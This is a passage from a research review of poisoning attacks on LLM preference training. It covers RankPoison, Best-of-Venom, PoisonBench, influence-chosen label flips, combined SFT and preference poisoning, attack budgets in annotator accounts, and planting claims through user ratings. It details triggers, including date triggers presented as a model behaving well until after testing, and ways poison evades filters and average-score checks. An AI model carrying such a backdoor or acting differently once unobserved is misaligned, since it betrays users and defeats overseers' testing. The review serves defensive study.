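Carefully selecting which labels to flip made replies 36% longer than the clean model's, compared with 16% for random flips, and did less harm to safety. The share of harmful replies still rose by a third. But the average score from a clean reward model rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.69, so a laboratory watching only that score would have seen an improvement. The padding also looks innocent. When asked how to make a bomb at home, the clean model refused in 46 tokens, while the poisoned model took 127 tokens to refuse and kept repeating that bombs are illegal.

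The similarity step involved a trade-off. Without it, replies grew to 116 tokens on average, but 16.7% of them were harmful, which a routine safety test might well detect. The same approach also worked when Wang and colleagues flipped labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks. Exclamation marks then appeared in 76% of replies, compared with 2% for the clean model.

They also tried a backdoor whose trigger was a question beginning with "How". A rater with no say over the prompts could use such a trigger, because ordinary prompts already contain it. The common trigger made the attack less precise, however, because the backdoor also affected other questions. Replies were longer than the clean model's on 70% of "How" questions and on 54% of other questions, and the share of harmful replies to those other questions rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

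RankPoison assumes the attacker knows an unrealistic amount. Its main version uses a clean reward model that only the laboratory would have, although a public harm classifier worked about as well. It also searches the entire dataset, and this requirement is harder to get around because a real rater sees only their own pairs. A rater could follow a crude version by eye, picking the longer answer whenever two answers look equally safe, but nobody has tested how well that works.

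### Promoting a company or a cause

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model praise or attack a chosen target without any trigger. Their six targets were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. This attacker has more power than a rater because they can add new preference pairs with answers written for the purpose. In a commercial supply chain, the attacker would be an expert who writes example answers, or someone who publishes a free dataset that a laboratory later downloads.

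Baumgärtner and colleagues created the planted answers by having Google's PaLM 2 rewrite good replies to mention the target favourably or unfavourably. For a positive campaign, they ranked the flattering reply above one that the original annotators had rejected in most of the planted pairs. In the rest, they ranked either the flattering reply or the rejected one above a hostile reply, to teach tone. Without these extra pairs, the reward model favoured any mention of the target, including insults.

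They added 2,000 such pairs to Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%) and 3,500 to a larger set drawn from Reddit votes (1%), and also put the planted replies into the fine-tuning data. They used best-of-N instead of PPO. In this simpler method, the language model generates 32 replies to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model is trained on the chosen replies. They repeated this three times with an 11B model.

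Baumgärtner and colleagues tested 24 attacks, combining six targets, two tones and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the share of replies that mentioned the target in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 18 succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism, and ten of the twelve positive attacks ended with the target in at least 95% of replies. A chatbot that mentioned Coca-Cola whatever the question would attract attention within hours, and the researchers acknowledge that a real attacker would want mentions only on suitable prompts.

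The study is also known for two conclusions about defence. The first is the study's claim that detection doesn't work against this kind of poison, and it is weaker than summaries usually suggest. The study measured how similar the planted replies were to the original good ones in wording and meaning, found them very similar, and inferred that a filter looking for outliers would miss them, but it didn't test one. Its own figures leave some chance that detection could work. By a standard measure of difference between word distributions, the planted replies were about twice as far from the good replies as the rejected ones were in Anthropic's data, and about three times as far in the Reddit data.

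The second conclusion is that a laboratory can weaken the attack by training the reward model and the language model on data from separate sources. The attack relies on poisoning both models, because the language model has to produce replies that mention Shell and the reward model has to score them above other replies. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the attack generally succeeded only when the poisoned reward model rated the planted reply above the original best reply in at least 83% of pairs. To imitate separate sources, they used a clean reward model to select among replies written by a poisoned language model. It selected few planted mentions in the early rounds, but more in later rounds, when most of the available replies mentioned the target.

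This was a simulation, because no language model was trained on the clean reward model's choices. On the Reddit data, even the clean reward model scored the planted reply above the original best one in about 65% of pairs, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more polished answers than Reddit users do. Separate sources would probably help, but a clean reward model won't always rank a well-written advertisement low.

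In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made this kind of promotion depend on a trigger and tested it on many more models, 21 in the first version of the paper and 22 in the version published in 2025. Four of the benchmark's eight scenarios insert a name or topic into replies, and the other four each damage one quality of the replies. In all eight, the trigger is the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt, and the training method is DPO. For the insertions, they poisoned 3% of Anthropic's data by having a language model lightly edit the preferred answer to mention the target.

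The table shows the trigger's effect across the 22 models. For names and topics, the effect is the percentage-point rise in the share of replies that mention the target. For qualities, it is the number of points by which the score from a separate reward model drops.

| Scenario | Least affected model | Median model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Tesla | 0.4 | 4 | 77 |
| Mentions Trump | 1.3 | 20 | 96 |
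| Mentions Starbucks | 0.4 | 18 | 98 |
| Mentions immigration | 0.1 | 32 | 82 |
| Less helpful | 21 | 43 | 58 |
| Worse at following instructions | 15 | 40 | 48 |
| Less truthful | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Less honest | 0.2 | 5 | 12 |

Results vary widely across the first four rows, and even a single model can be hard to predict. Mistral, a 7B model, mentioned Starbucks in 86% of triggered replies but Tesla in only 4%. The low numbers offer little reassurance, because "What do you think?" is a poor trigger. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with SUDO, the Tesla result for Llama-3-8b rose from 6 to 97 points. "Please" did badly on both models they tried it on. Phrases that don't fit the surrounding text worked best, as one would expect if honest data containing the same phrase dilute the attack.

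Promotion also lowered the quality of some triggered replies. A clean version of Qwen-1.5-14b beat the dataset's preferred answer for helpfulness in 58% of comparisons. After the Trump attack, this fell to 26%, on a sample of 100 prompts. Phi-2, a small model that hardly learned the insertions, got no worse.

Fu and colleagues then moved the poison from the preference pairs to the fine-tuning examples, and the attack's average success rose from 4% to 86% for Phi-2 and from 43% to 95% for Llama-3-8b. Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, found fine-tuning alone too weak. The results probably differ because the attacks had such different goals. A model can learn by imitation to insert the word "Tesla" into a reply, since this is the same small change on every topic, whereas answering any harmful request is a much broader change in behaviour.

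More recent work supports the view that annotators who write answers are more dangerous than those who rate them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two small models through training data supplied by an outsider. With supervised fine-tuning, the models did what the attacker wanted on 92% to 100% of triggered test inputs. With DPO, they did so on at most 30%. The DPO models had learned to rank the poisoned answer higher, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts. Rando and Tramèr had the same difficulty with PPO, where they could easily reverse the ranking but found it hard to change the replies.

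### Doing worse on cue

In the last four PoisonBench scenarios, the attacker only has to add a trigger to the prompt and flip the label, without writing any answers. These scenarios use UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. To make a model less truthful, for example, Fu and colleagues looked for pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed in truthfulness, and marked the less truthful one as better. They did this to 5% of the data, about 3,100 pairs. A reviewer who checked one of these labels would see a choice between two similarly good answers, which honest annotators could also disagree about.

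Helpfulness and instruction-following scores fell sharply in most models when the trigger appeared, while truthfulness and honesty scores fell less. Without the trigger, scores usually stayed within two points of the clean model's. The practical danger is that this kind of sabotage looks like ordinary poor performance. If a model gives a vague answer whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, the user will most likely blame the model or rewrite the question.

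Some of these backdoors also responded to triggers that were absent from the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues first tested paraphrases of the trigger sentence. The original sentence cut Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score by 48 points, while "What are your thoughts?" cut it by 19 and "How do you see it?" by only 2. So a tester might set off a backdoor by accident with similar wording, but the effect could be too small to notice.

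Fu and colleagues got a more worrying result with dates. They added "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" to the poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 to the clean ones. The trained models also behaved badly when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, which had never appeared in training. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year up to 2023, 27 for 2024 and 2025, 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. Version numbers had a similar effect. Nobody would have to type a secret phrase to trigger such a backdoor, because developers often tell a chatbot today's date. The bad behaviour could therefore begin in a chosen year, after safety testing has finished.

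The models learned a cut-off between two groups of numbers, which requires no notion of being in training. The paper therefore reads a lot into the result when it presents it as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once people use it. The set-up also gives the attacker more than the 3% of records it formally controls, because the other 97% carried dates too. An annotator couldn't add dates to those other records, but a laboratory that puts dates into its training prompts might create the same conditions by accident.

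### Why ordinary tests miss these behaviours

Laboratories usually judge a model by its average score on a fixed set of questions. Those questions won't contain a trigger known only to the attacker, so the test won't activate the backdoor. Like Rando and Tramèr's reward models, Baumgärtner and colleagues' stayed as accurate on clean pairs as before, at about 72%.

Average scores can also hide damage that is obvious from reading the replies. In the samples that Rando and Tramèr published, both models trained with 10% poison answered clean prompts with only three dots. Their average safety score on clean prompts still held steady, presumably because an empty reply is harmless.

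Wu and colleagues designed poisoned data to raise scores on a public benchmark, which would give developers a reason to adopt the data. When the attacker supplied only the training data and did not alter the test, scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points and the model still acquired the backdoor. One of these backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests for help with preventing self-harm or overdoses. The topic itself triggered the refusals, so the data contained no unusual trigger word to find.

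Behaviour without a secret trigger is easier to see, but a tester has to recognise it as wrong. Longer answers, for example, may not look wrong, because honest annotators like them too. Baumgärtner and colleagues calculated that picking the longer reply matches the human label 59% of the time in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A laboratory whose model became wordier after a round of feedback would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

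Filtering the training data has worked badly in the few trials so far. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss, because they expected false labels to be the hardest to learn. The average reply shrank from 86 tokens to 77, still well above the 63 tokens seen with clean data. The share of harmful replies rose from 9.9% to 12%, probably because the filter had also removed useful safety examples. Wu and colleagues found that their poisoned examples had a lower loss than clean ones after two passes of training. A trigger that always leads to the same answer is easy to learn, so a filter that discards hard examples keeps the poisoned ones. They suggest that discarding the easiest examples instead might work better. A second filter, which looked for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none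 in the other two.

Counting words might be enough to detect a promotion attack. According to Fu and colleagues, the word "Tesla" appears 56 times in the preferred answers of Anthropic's training set, and their attack adds about 4,800 answers containing it. A laboratory that compared each new batch with older ones would see the company's name become more than 80 times as common. An attacker could hide better by adding fewer poisoned answers or by promoting something that already comes up often, such as a large political party.

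Checking the labels can also fail, because an attack doesn't always need false ones. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that read images as well as text. They left every prompt, answer and label correct and changed only the pixels of some training pictures, too slightly for people to notice. They calculated the changes so that training on these pairs would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a false answer. In one task, they tried to make a model misidentify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Across their tasks, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned. The calculation requires the starting model's weights, so the method suits someone attacking an open model better than it suits a contractor.

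Removing a known backdoor is comparatively easy. Fu and colleagues retrained a version of Qwen-1.5-14b that mentioned Tesla in 5,546 of 8,552 triggered replies. One method of retraining cut this to five and another to zero. The first requires knowing the trigger and the second requires the poisoned examples, so neither helps a laboratory that doesn't yet suspect a backdoor.

### What small models leave open

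The largest model in the four original studies has 32 billion parameters, and the largest trained with PPO has 13 billion. The studies' results on model size are mixed. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between 7B and 13B. In PoisonBench, insertion attacks worked better on larger Qwen-2.5 models up to 14B, then less well at 32B, while in the Yi family the larger model was more resistant.

In the scenarios that damage quality, the average drop within the Qwen-2.5 family grows with every step up in size, from 16 points at 0.5B to 33 at 32B. But larger models also start from higher scores. For helpfulness, the 0.5B model fell from 46 to about 10 and the 14B model from 65 to about 12, so they ended up almost equally bad. None of these results supports a confident guess about a frontier model.

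The data may matter more than the size. All four studies used Anthropic's 2022 dataset in at least one experiment, so they are less independent of one another than they seem. The dataset's answers came from models other than the ones under attack. A real annotator works with the current model's answers, which could help or hinder an attack. The annotator could keep adjusting their prompts to draw out a harmful reply, but a well-trained model may never write one.

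The training was also crude by current standards. Even without poisoned data, both of Rando and Tramèr's PPO models answered "Sorry, what?" to a question about running someone over. None of the four studies tested rubrics, and none included a vendor's reviewers or a check on individual annotators, either of which would make an attack harder.

It is unclear how the best-known figure, 5% of Rando and Tramèr's data or about 2,100 pairs, scales to larger datasets. If success depends on the share of pairs corrupted, an attacker would have to corrupt 50,000 pairs in a dataset of a million. If it depends on the absolute number, 2,100 might still be enough, and a handful of full-time annotators could produce that many in a few weeks.

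## How many bad labels does an attack need?

The best-known answer is the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed with PPO. Other researchers have since built working attacks with 0.5%, while one attack with 10% mostly failed. The results depend on the training method, which pairs the attacker corrupts and whether the attacker also has access to the SFT data. Estimating the effort an attack takes also requires converting the percentage into a number of labels and people.

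### Choosing which pairs to corrupt

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same 42,537 Anthropic pairs but trained three 7B models (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) with DPO. The attack was also of the same kind, with a trigger at the end of the prompt and a flipped label. When they corrupted pairs at random, they needed 4% to 5% of the data, much as with PPO. When they corrupted the most influential pairs, 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, had a similar effect.

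They measured influence by first training a clean model, then finding the pairs on which it most strongly favoured the answer that people had chosen. Reversing those labels creates the largest errors. The table gives their results for Llama 2 after five passes over the data. GPT-4 rated how harmful the triggered replies were, from 1 to 5.

| Share corrupted | Pairs | Chosen at random | Chosen by influence |
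|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The 0.5% figure depends on the length of training and the model. After two training passes instead of five, the influential pairs scored only 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random ones. The attack also affected Mistral much more strongly at 1% than at 0.5%. So 212 pairs seems to be close to the minimum an attack needs, given long training and a susceptible model.

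Many flipped labels in this dataset probably add little to an attack, which would help explain why it matters which pairs an attacker selects. Sanderson and colleagues print a pair in which someone asks how to ambush Joe Biden. One answer claims not to know, and the other says that this is a very serious question. Reversing that label teaches a model almost nothing about obeying harmful requests. Yet Rando and Tramèr also tried corrupting only the pairs with the clearest difference in harmfulness, and their reward model was no easier to poison than with random pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that selecting pairs helps less with PPO because it has two steps, first training a reward model and then reinforcement learning.

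An ordinary annotator could hardly use this method, because it requires the whole dataset and a model much like the one under attack. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by only 22%, and Llama 2's list shared almost nothing with either. An insider at the laboratory has both the data and the model, and someone who publishes a free dataset for a well-known open model might too. For a contractor who sees only their own pairs, the figures for randomly chosen pairs are a better guide.

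Without a trigger, the attack became impractical. Corrupting the most influential 25% of pairs did about as much damage as corrupting a random 50%.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned pairs with methods borrowed from research on image classifiers. They looked for pairs that stood out in the model's internal representations, in their effect on its weights, or by having an unusually high loss. None of these methods caught most of the poisoned pairs. However, removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the influential poisoned pairs, though it missed most of the random ones, so the paper's conclusion that such attacks evade existing anomaly detection is a little too strong. Choosing influential pairs lets an attacker use fewer of them, but it may also make them easier to find. This result comes from one Mistral model with 5% poison, but it fits the suggestion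 by Wu and colleagues that filters should discard the easiest examples.

### Poisoning two stages at once

Most experiments corrupt only one dataset, but Sanderson and colleagues corrupted both the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and the preference data, using the same trigger sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." The SFT set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. They report the SFT poisoning rate as a share of those refusals, so "2%" means they replaced 90 refusals with harmful answers.

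Those 90 examples were enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of triggered requests straight after SFT. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought the rate close to zero, so a laboratory testing at that point would have thought the problem was gone. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, after DPO. The counts assume training on all of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs.

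| SFT examples corrupted | Preference pairs corrupted | Total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (4%) | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 90 (2%) | 213 (0.5%) | 303 | 60.8% |
| 23 (0.5%) | 425 (1%) | 448 | 100% |
| 0 | 638 (1.5%) | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 851 (2%) | 851 | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack looks negligible until somebody combines them. For DPO this overstates the result, since poisoning 1.5% of the preference data produced nearly all of the effect on its own. Their comparison of budgets also adds up percentages of two different datasets. By that method, 2% plus 0.5% is a bigger budget than 0.5% plus 1%, even though it corrupts fewer examples (303 rather than 448). The table therefore supports the claim that corrupting a few SFT examples reduces the amount of preference data an attacker has to corrupt, but it's weaker evidence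 about how best to divide the effort between the two datasets. They also counted replies such as "I'm here to help with that request" as compliance, so some of the successes contain nothing harmful.

Poisoning both datasets mattered much more with PPO. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect when the SFT data were clean, but the attack worked on the larger models when 2% of the SFT data were also poisoned. In Llama-3 8B, even 0.5% SFT poison, about 22 examples, made triggered replies visibly more harmful. The combined attack did not work on Qwen3 1.7B, even with 10% of the reward model's data corrupted.

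The formula for the model that best satisfies the PPO goal suggests why the two stages need each other. If every harmful reply to a triggered prompt earns one reward and every refusal another, the formula reduces to

$$\log\frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})}=\log\frac{P_{\text{sft}}(\text{comply})}{P_{\text{sft}}(\text{refuse})}+\frac{r_{\text{comply}}-r_{\text{refuse}}}{\beta}$$

Sanderson and colleagues set $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty, to 0.3. The other numbers in this example are invented. A clean SFT model complies with one triggered request in a million, and a poisoned one complies with nine in ten. A poisoned reward model scores complying 2 points higher than refusing, and a clean one scores it 2 points lower.

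| SFT model | Reward model | Compliance after ideal PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | 1.1% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 0.08% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 99.99% |

Because of the drift penalty, a clean SFT model protects against a bad reward model, but poisoning the SFT model removes that protection. Real PPO is harder to attack than this ideal version, since a reply that the model produces once in a million attempts will never come up in training. DPO learns from stored replies, so the model doesn't have to produce a reply before it can be trained on it. This is probably why poisoned preferences alone were enough to attack DPO.

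This result is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's. In their main experiments they also put the poisoned answers into the SFT data, so their 5% figure describes an attack on both stages. But they say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean SFT data. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect with clean SFT data. The difference isn't explained by how they measured success, because they also scored the replies with a clean reward model, as Rando and Tramèr did, and saw no shift in Llama-3 8B.

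Both results could still be right. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on thousands of flat refusals, while Rando and Tramèr's models imitated the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, some of which dodge the question. A model that dodges may be more likely to say something harmful during PPO. The drift penalty could also explain the difference. In the invented example, if $\beta$ were lowered from 0.3 to 0.1, the poisoned reward model would be enough on its own, with 99.8% compliance. Testing these explanations would require running both recipes side by side. Until then, 5% is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who reaches both stages and probably too low for one who only ranks answers. A laboratory that fine-tunes on the preferred answers gives a single annotator access to both stages.

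Two attackers who don't know about each other gain much less from this. Sanderson and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B with one trigger in the SFT data and a different one in the preference data. After DPO, the preference trigger worked well and the SFT trigger only slightly. After PPO, neither had much effect. The danger comes from one group placing people in two kinds of job and giving them the same trigger. Adding a round of clean DPO between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO also helped, largely removing the backdoor before PPO could revive it.

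### When the model learns the preference but not the behaviour

Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that DPO can also resist poisoning. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, twenty times the share in the smallest attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues, and started from models whose SFT data was clean. The trigger was any prompt about artificial intelligence. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without the negative view.

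Before DPO, Pythia-2.8B gave the negative answer the higher probability in 6.5% of these pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B in 1.3%. After DPO, the figures were 98.7% and 99.6%, so the models had learned the preference almost perfectly. But when Wu and colleagues gave them new prompts about AI, 30% of Pythia's replies and only 7% of Qwen's expressed the negative view.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, not on how likely either answer is. Suppose the poisoned answer starts with a log-probability of −100 and the clean one with −95, and training moves them to −102 and −115. The poisoned answer is now far more likely than the clean one, so the model has learned the pair. But the model is also less likely to write the poisoned answer than it was before training. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may not mention AI's faults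 at all.

It is less clear why the attacks by Sanderson and colleagues succeeded with so much less poisoned data, but the main reason may be their different goal. A model that refuses a harmful request can usually answer it, so flipped labels only have to change which of the two it does. The models Wu and colleagues trained, by contrast, hardly ever complained about AI unprompted. Wu and colleagues also made only one training pass and adjusted a small set of added weights, whereas Sanderson and colleagues adjusted the whole model. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Still, anyone who checks only whether a poisoned model ranks the attacker's answer higher will overestimate the attack.

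### What a single flip can do

Two groups have worked out how far false labels can move a model in a setting simple enough for proofs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO on "log-linear" models, which describe each prompt and answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features and written $\psi(x,y)$. Training changes only the weight given to each feature. The gradient measures how strongly, and in what direction, the data change those weights.

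Their main observation is that flipping one label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the weights are at that moment:

$$\Delta g=\beta\,\big(\psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer preferred before the flip. The reason is visible in the bank-caller example. When the gap between the two scores is 1, the honest label pushes it up with a force of 0.27 and the reversed label pushes it down with a force of 0.73. The flip therefore changes the total push by exactly 1. If the gap is 3, the forces are 0.05 and 0.95, and the change is again 1. The two forces are the probabilities of opposite choices, so they always add up to 1.

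This gives a minimum number of flips. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean training loss at the weights the attacker wants, which measures how hard clean training would push the model away from them. The flips have to cancel that push. If no feature list has a length above 1, one flip contributes at most $2\beta$, so an attacker who can tolerate a leftover push of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

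$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

flips. With $\beta=0.1$, cancelling a push of 100 takes at least 500. The push is usually larger for a target further from what honest labels would produce, so ambitious attacks cost more.

The flips must also push in the same direction. Yang and colleagues prove limits that depend on how similar the corrupted pairs are to one another. A hundred flips that push the same way can have a hundred times the effect of one. If they push in unrelated directions, their combined effect is at most ten times that of one, because it grows only with the square root of the number of flips. A shared trigger gives every flip a common direction, which may partly explain why backdoors need so many fewer labels than general sabotage.

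None of this transfers directly to a large language model, because its features change during training, which changes the effect of each flip. Finding the smallest set of flips is also computationally hard in general. The experiments on real preferences were small, with seven flips among 50 comparisons and ten among 401. Yang and colleagues built each target from a known set of flips, which guaranteed that a solution existed.

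In the log-linear setting, two different sets of flips produce the same model if their total push is the same. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, used the same kind of redundancy in reward models to reduce the number of flips needed by RankPoison, the method that makes answers longer. They started with the flips RankPoison chose and looked for a smaller set that should train the same reward model. This reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30% on a dataset of 160,800 pairs and by 8% to 13% on one of 73,907 pairs, but gave no reduction on one of 3,820 pairs.

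The reduction in flips depends on the number of pairs per feature. The models in these tests had between 3,072 and 5,120 features, so the largest dataset had many interchangeable combinations of flips and the smallest had none. In this respect, a bigger dataset helps the attacker. But some of the reduction came from weakening the attack. On the largest dataset, the original flips made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer, while the smaller set made them 27% longer. The smaller set still had about 5,600 flips, and finding it required access to every pair. Kusaka and colleagues treat the attacker as an annotator, but an insider fits their assumptions better.

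An attacker who can add new pairs has more freedom than one who can only flip labels. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many added pairs would be enough to turn a model into one of the attacker's choosing. For both RLHF and DPO, that number grows in proportion to the number of clean pairs already in the dataset. The theorems show only that this many pairs are enough, so a cleverer attack might manage with fewer, but Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that the attacker needs this many.

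Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum for DPO, but it shrinks as the dataset grows because their formula subtracts the number of clean pairs. For a large dataset, the minimum falls below zero and rules out no attack. The same subtraction weakens their comparison of the two methods, in which DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the attacker's target moves away from the starting model. On a dataset of realistic size, the comparison may guarantee nothing, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which DPO was easier to poison.

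### Does the number grow with the dataset?

The answer might depend on the attack. Honest pairs outweigh a saboteur who reverses every label, as in the earlier example of 500 raters, and doubling the number of honest pairs doubles their effect. Honest pairs do little against an attack that uses a rare trigger. In a log-linear model where the trigger has its own features, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the weights on those features, and that penalty doesn't grow with the dataset. So an attacker who reverses every label needs a share of the data, while one who uses a rare trigger needs a fixed number of pairs.

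Experiments on other kinds of training data fit this second pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents. With 250, every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13B model's training text.

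They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, which is closer to an annotator's work. The result again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They saw the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Other SFT experiments gave similar numbers. Wu and colleagues reached at least 99% success on a sentiment task with 100 poisoned examples in 10,000, and Sanderson and colleagues needed 90 before the later training stages.

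The fine-tuning result from Souly and colleagues is limited evidence about safety data, because they always included exactly as many honest refusals as poisoned answers, and the clean data they increased were ordinary harmless requests. A laboratory that enlarges its harmlessness data also adds refusals. In a real language model, a harmful request with a trigger still resembles the same request without one, so the extra refusals might counteract the poisoning in a way that the simple log-linear case leaves out.

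Nobody has run the equivalent test on preference pairs. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of preference poisoning did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr, for instance, kept the dataset the same size in their experiments, so the share and the number of corrupted pairs rose together.

For some training methods more than others, it seems likely that a fixed number of bad labels is enough regardless of the dataset's size. DPO is the best candidate because it trains directly on stored examples, much as SFT does. A reward model also learns from stored pairs, and 212 bad ones were enough to make Rando and Tramèr's reward model score the harmful answer higher than the harmless one. With PPO, the language model also has to encounter the trigger often enough during training. If a laboratory draws its PPO prompts at random from a dataset ten times as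 large, with the same number of triggered prompts, those prompts will come up a tenth as often in a run of the same length. The share of bad labels therefore probably matters for PPO, as Rando and Tramèr's run with two passes also suggested.

Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. In a separate test on a 6.9B model, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switched the output from English to German, then continued training on clean text only. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A much larger preference dataset might have a similar effect if most of the clean pairs came after the poisoned ones.

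The missing experiment would keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed at, say, 400 while increasing the clean pairs from 10,000 to a million, with a reward model, a DPO model and a PPO model trained at each size.

### From percentages to people

Five per cent of Rando and Tramèr's data is about 2,130 labels. At 100 labels a day per account, 21 accounts could submit that many in about a day, or one account could do it in about a month of working days. The table shows the same calculation for other attacks. The rate of 100 a day is an assumption that suits quick comparisons between two answers.

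| Attack | Corrupted pairs | Accounts needed for one day |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a trigger, 0.5% chosen by influence | 212 | 2 |
| DPO with a trigger, 2% at random, on Qwen3 1.7B | 851 | 9 |
| PPO with a trigger, 5% | 2,127 | 21 |
| DPO without a trigger, 25% chosen by influence | 10,634 | 106 |
| RankPoison, 5% of 330,000 pairs | 16,500 | 165 |

These numbers look alarming because the datasets are small. Suppose a project has 10,000 contractors, about as many as OpenAI's projects reportedly reach, and each contributes 100 labels to a single dataset of a million pairs. If a PPO attack needs 5% of the data, the attacker must control 500 accounts, or one contractor in twenty. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of labels regardless of the dataset's size, 21 accounts are enough, and so is one patient person. Vendors could reasonably hope to notice 500 colluding accounts, but a single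 account that does slightly odd work on a few thousand pairs is much harder to spot.

The conversion rests on three assumptions that favour the attacker: every bad label gets past review, one person's label decides each pair, and the annotator is allowed to write the prompts. If reviewers reject half of the attacker's work, the attacker needs twice as many accounts.

Writing an example also takes longer than clicking on a preference. An expert who spends several hours on each task might finish two a day. At that rate, one person would need nine working weeks to write the 90 poisoned SFT examples in Sanderson and colleagues' PPO attack. The 22 or so that were enough for Llama-3 8B would take a little over two weeks, in addition to the 21 account-days for the preference labels.

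## Can ordinary users change a model through ratings and votes?

People can rate a chatbot's answers, or vote on the public websites that compare models, without being hired to do so. In experiments on small models, 200 dishonest ratings were enough to make a model write insecure code. Dishonest ratings also made the model choose false statements in multiple-choice questions, but it rarely repeated them when asked an open question. Honest ratings probably helped push a released version of ChatGPT in a direction OpenAI didn't want.

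A vendor can check an annotator's identity, withhold pay or end the contract. A laboratory has much less control over its users, who can often open a new account if it closes the old one. Users also choose their own prompts, which many paid raters can't do. But each user is one of very many, and the laboratory can ignore any rating.

### How a thumbs-up enters training

A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so it doesn't make a preference pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO, can train the language model on these single ratings. It makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely, and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, than they were before training. Developers can also train a second model to predict whether a user would press thumbs up, then use its prediction as a reward.

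*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, describes problems with predictions of user ratings. In a small study, the predictions agreed well with a reward model trained on preferences. But users tended to skip rating clarifying questions and rate the final answer instead, so the predictor learned to favour long answers over asking what the user meant. Many users also pressed thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was flattering them or wishing them good night. The predictor could even predict ratings well by recognising the type of conversation, since romantic role-play and image requests drew different proportions of positive ratings.

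After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using the predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They now use the predictions as one of several scores to rank answers the model has already written, then train the model on the best ones. This probably limits the damage a bad rating can do, because the other scores can outweigh it.

### Planting a claim with a coin toss

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker can't submit a false answer for training, so they have to get the model to write it first.

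The researchers did this by telling the model to flip a coin and reply that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that a wag is not a recognised species if it lands tails. The attacker gives the first reply a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. In a stronger version, the prompt also ends with "What is a Wag?", so that the model connects the rewarded reply with the question other people would ask.

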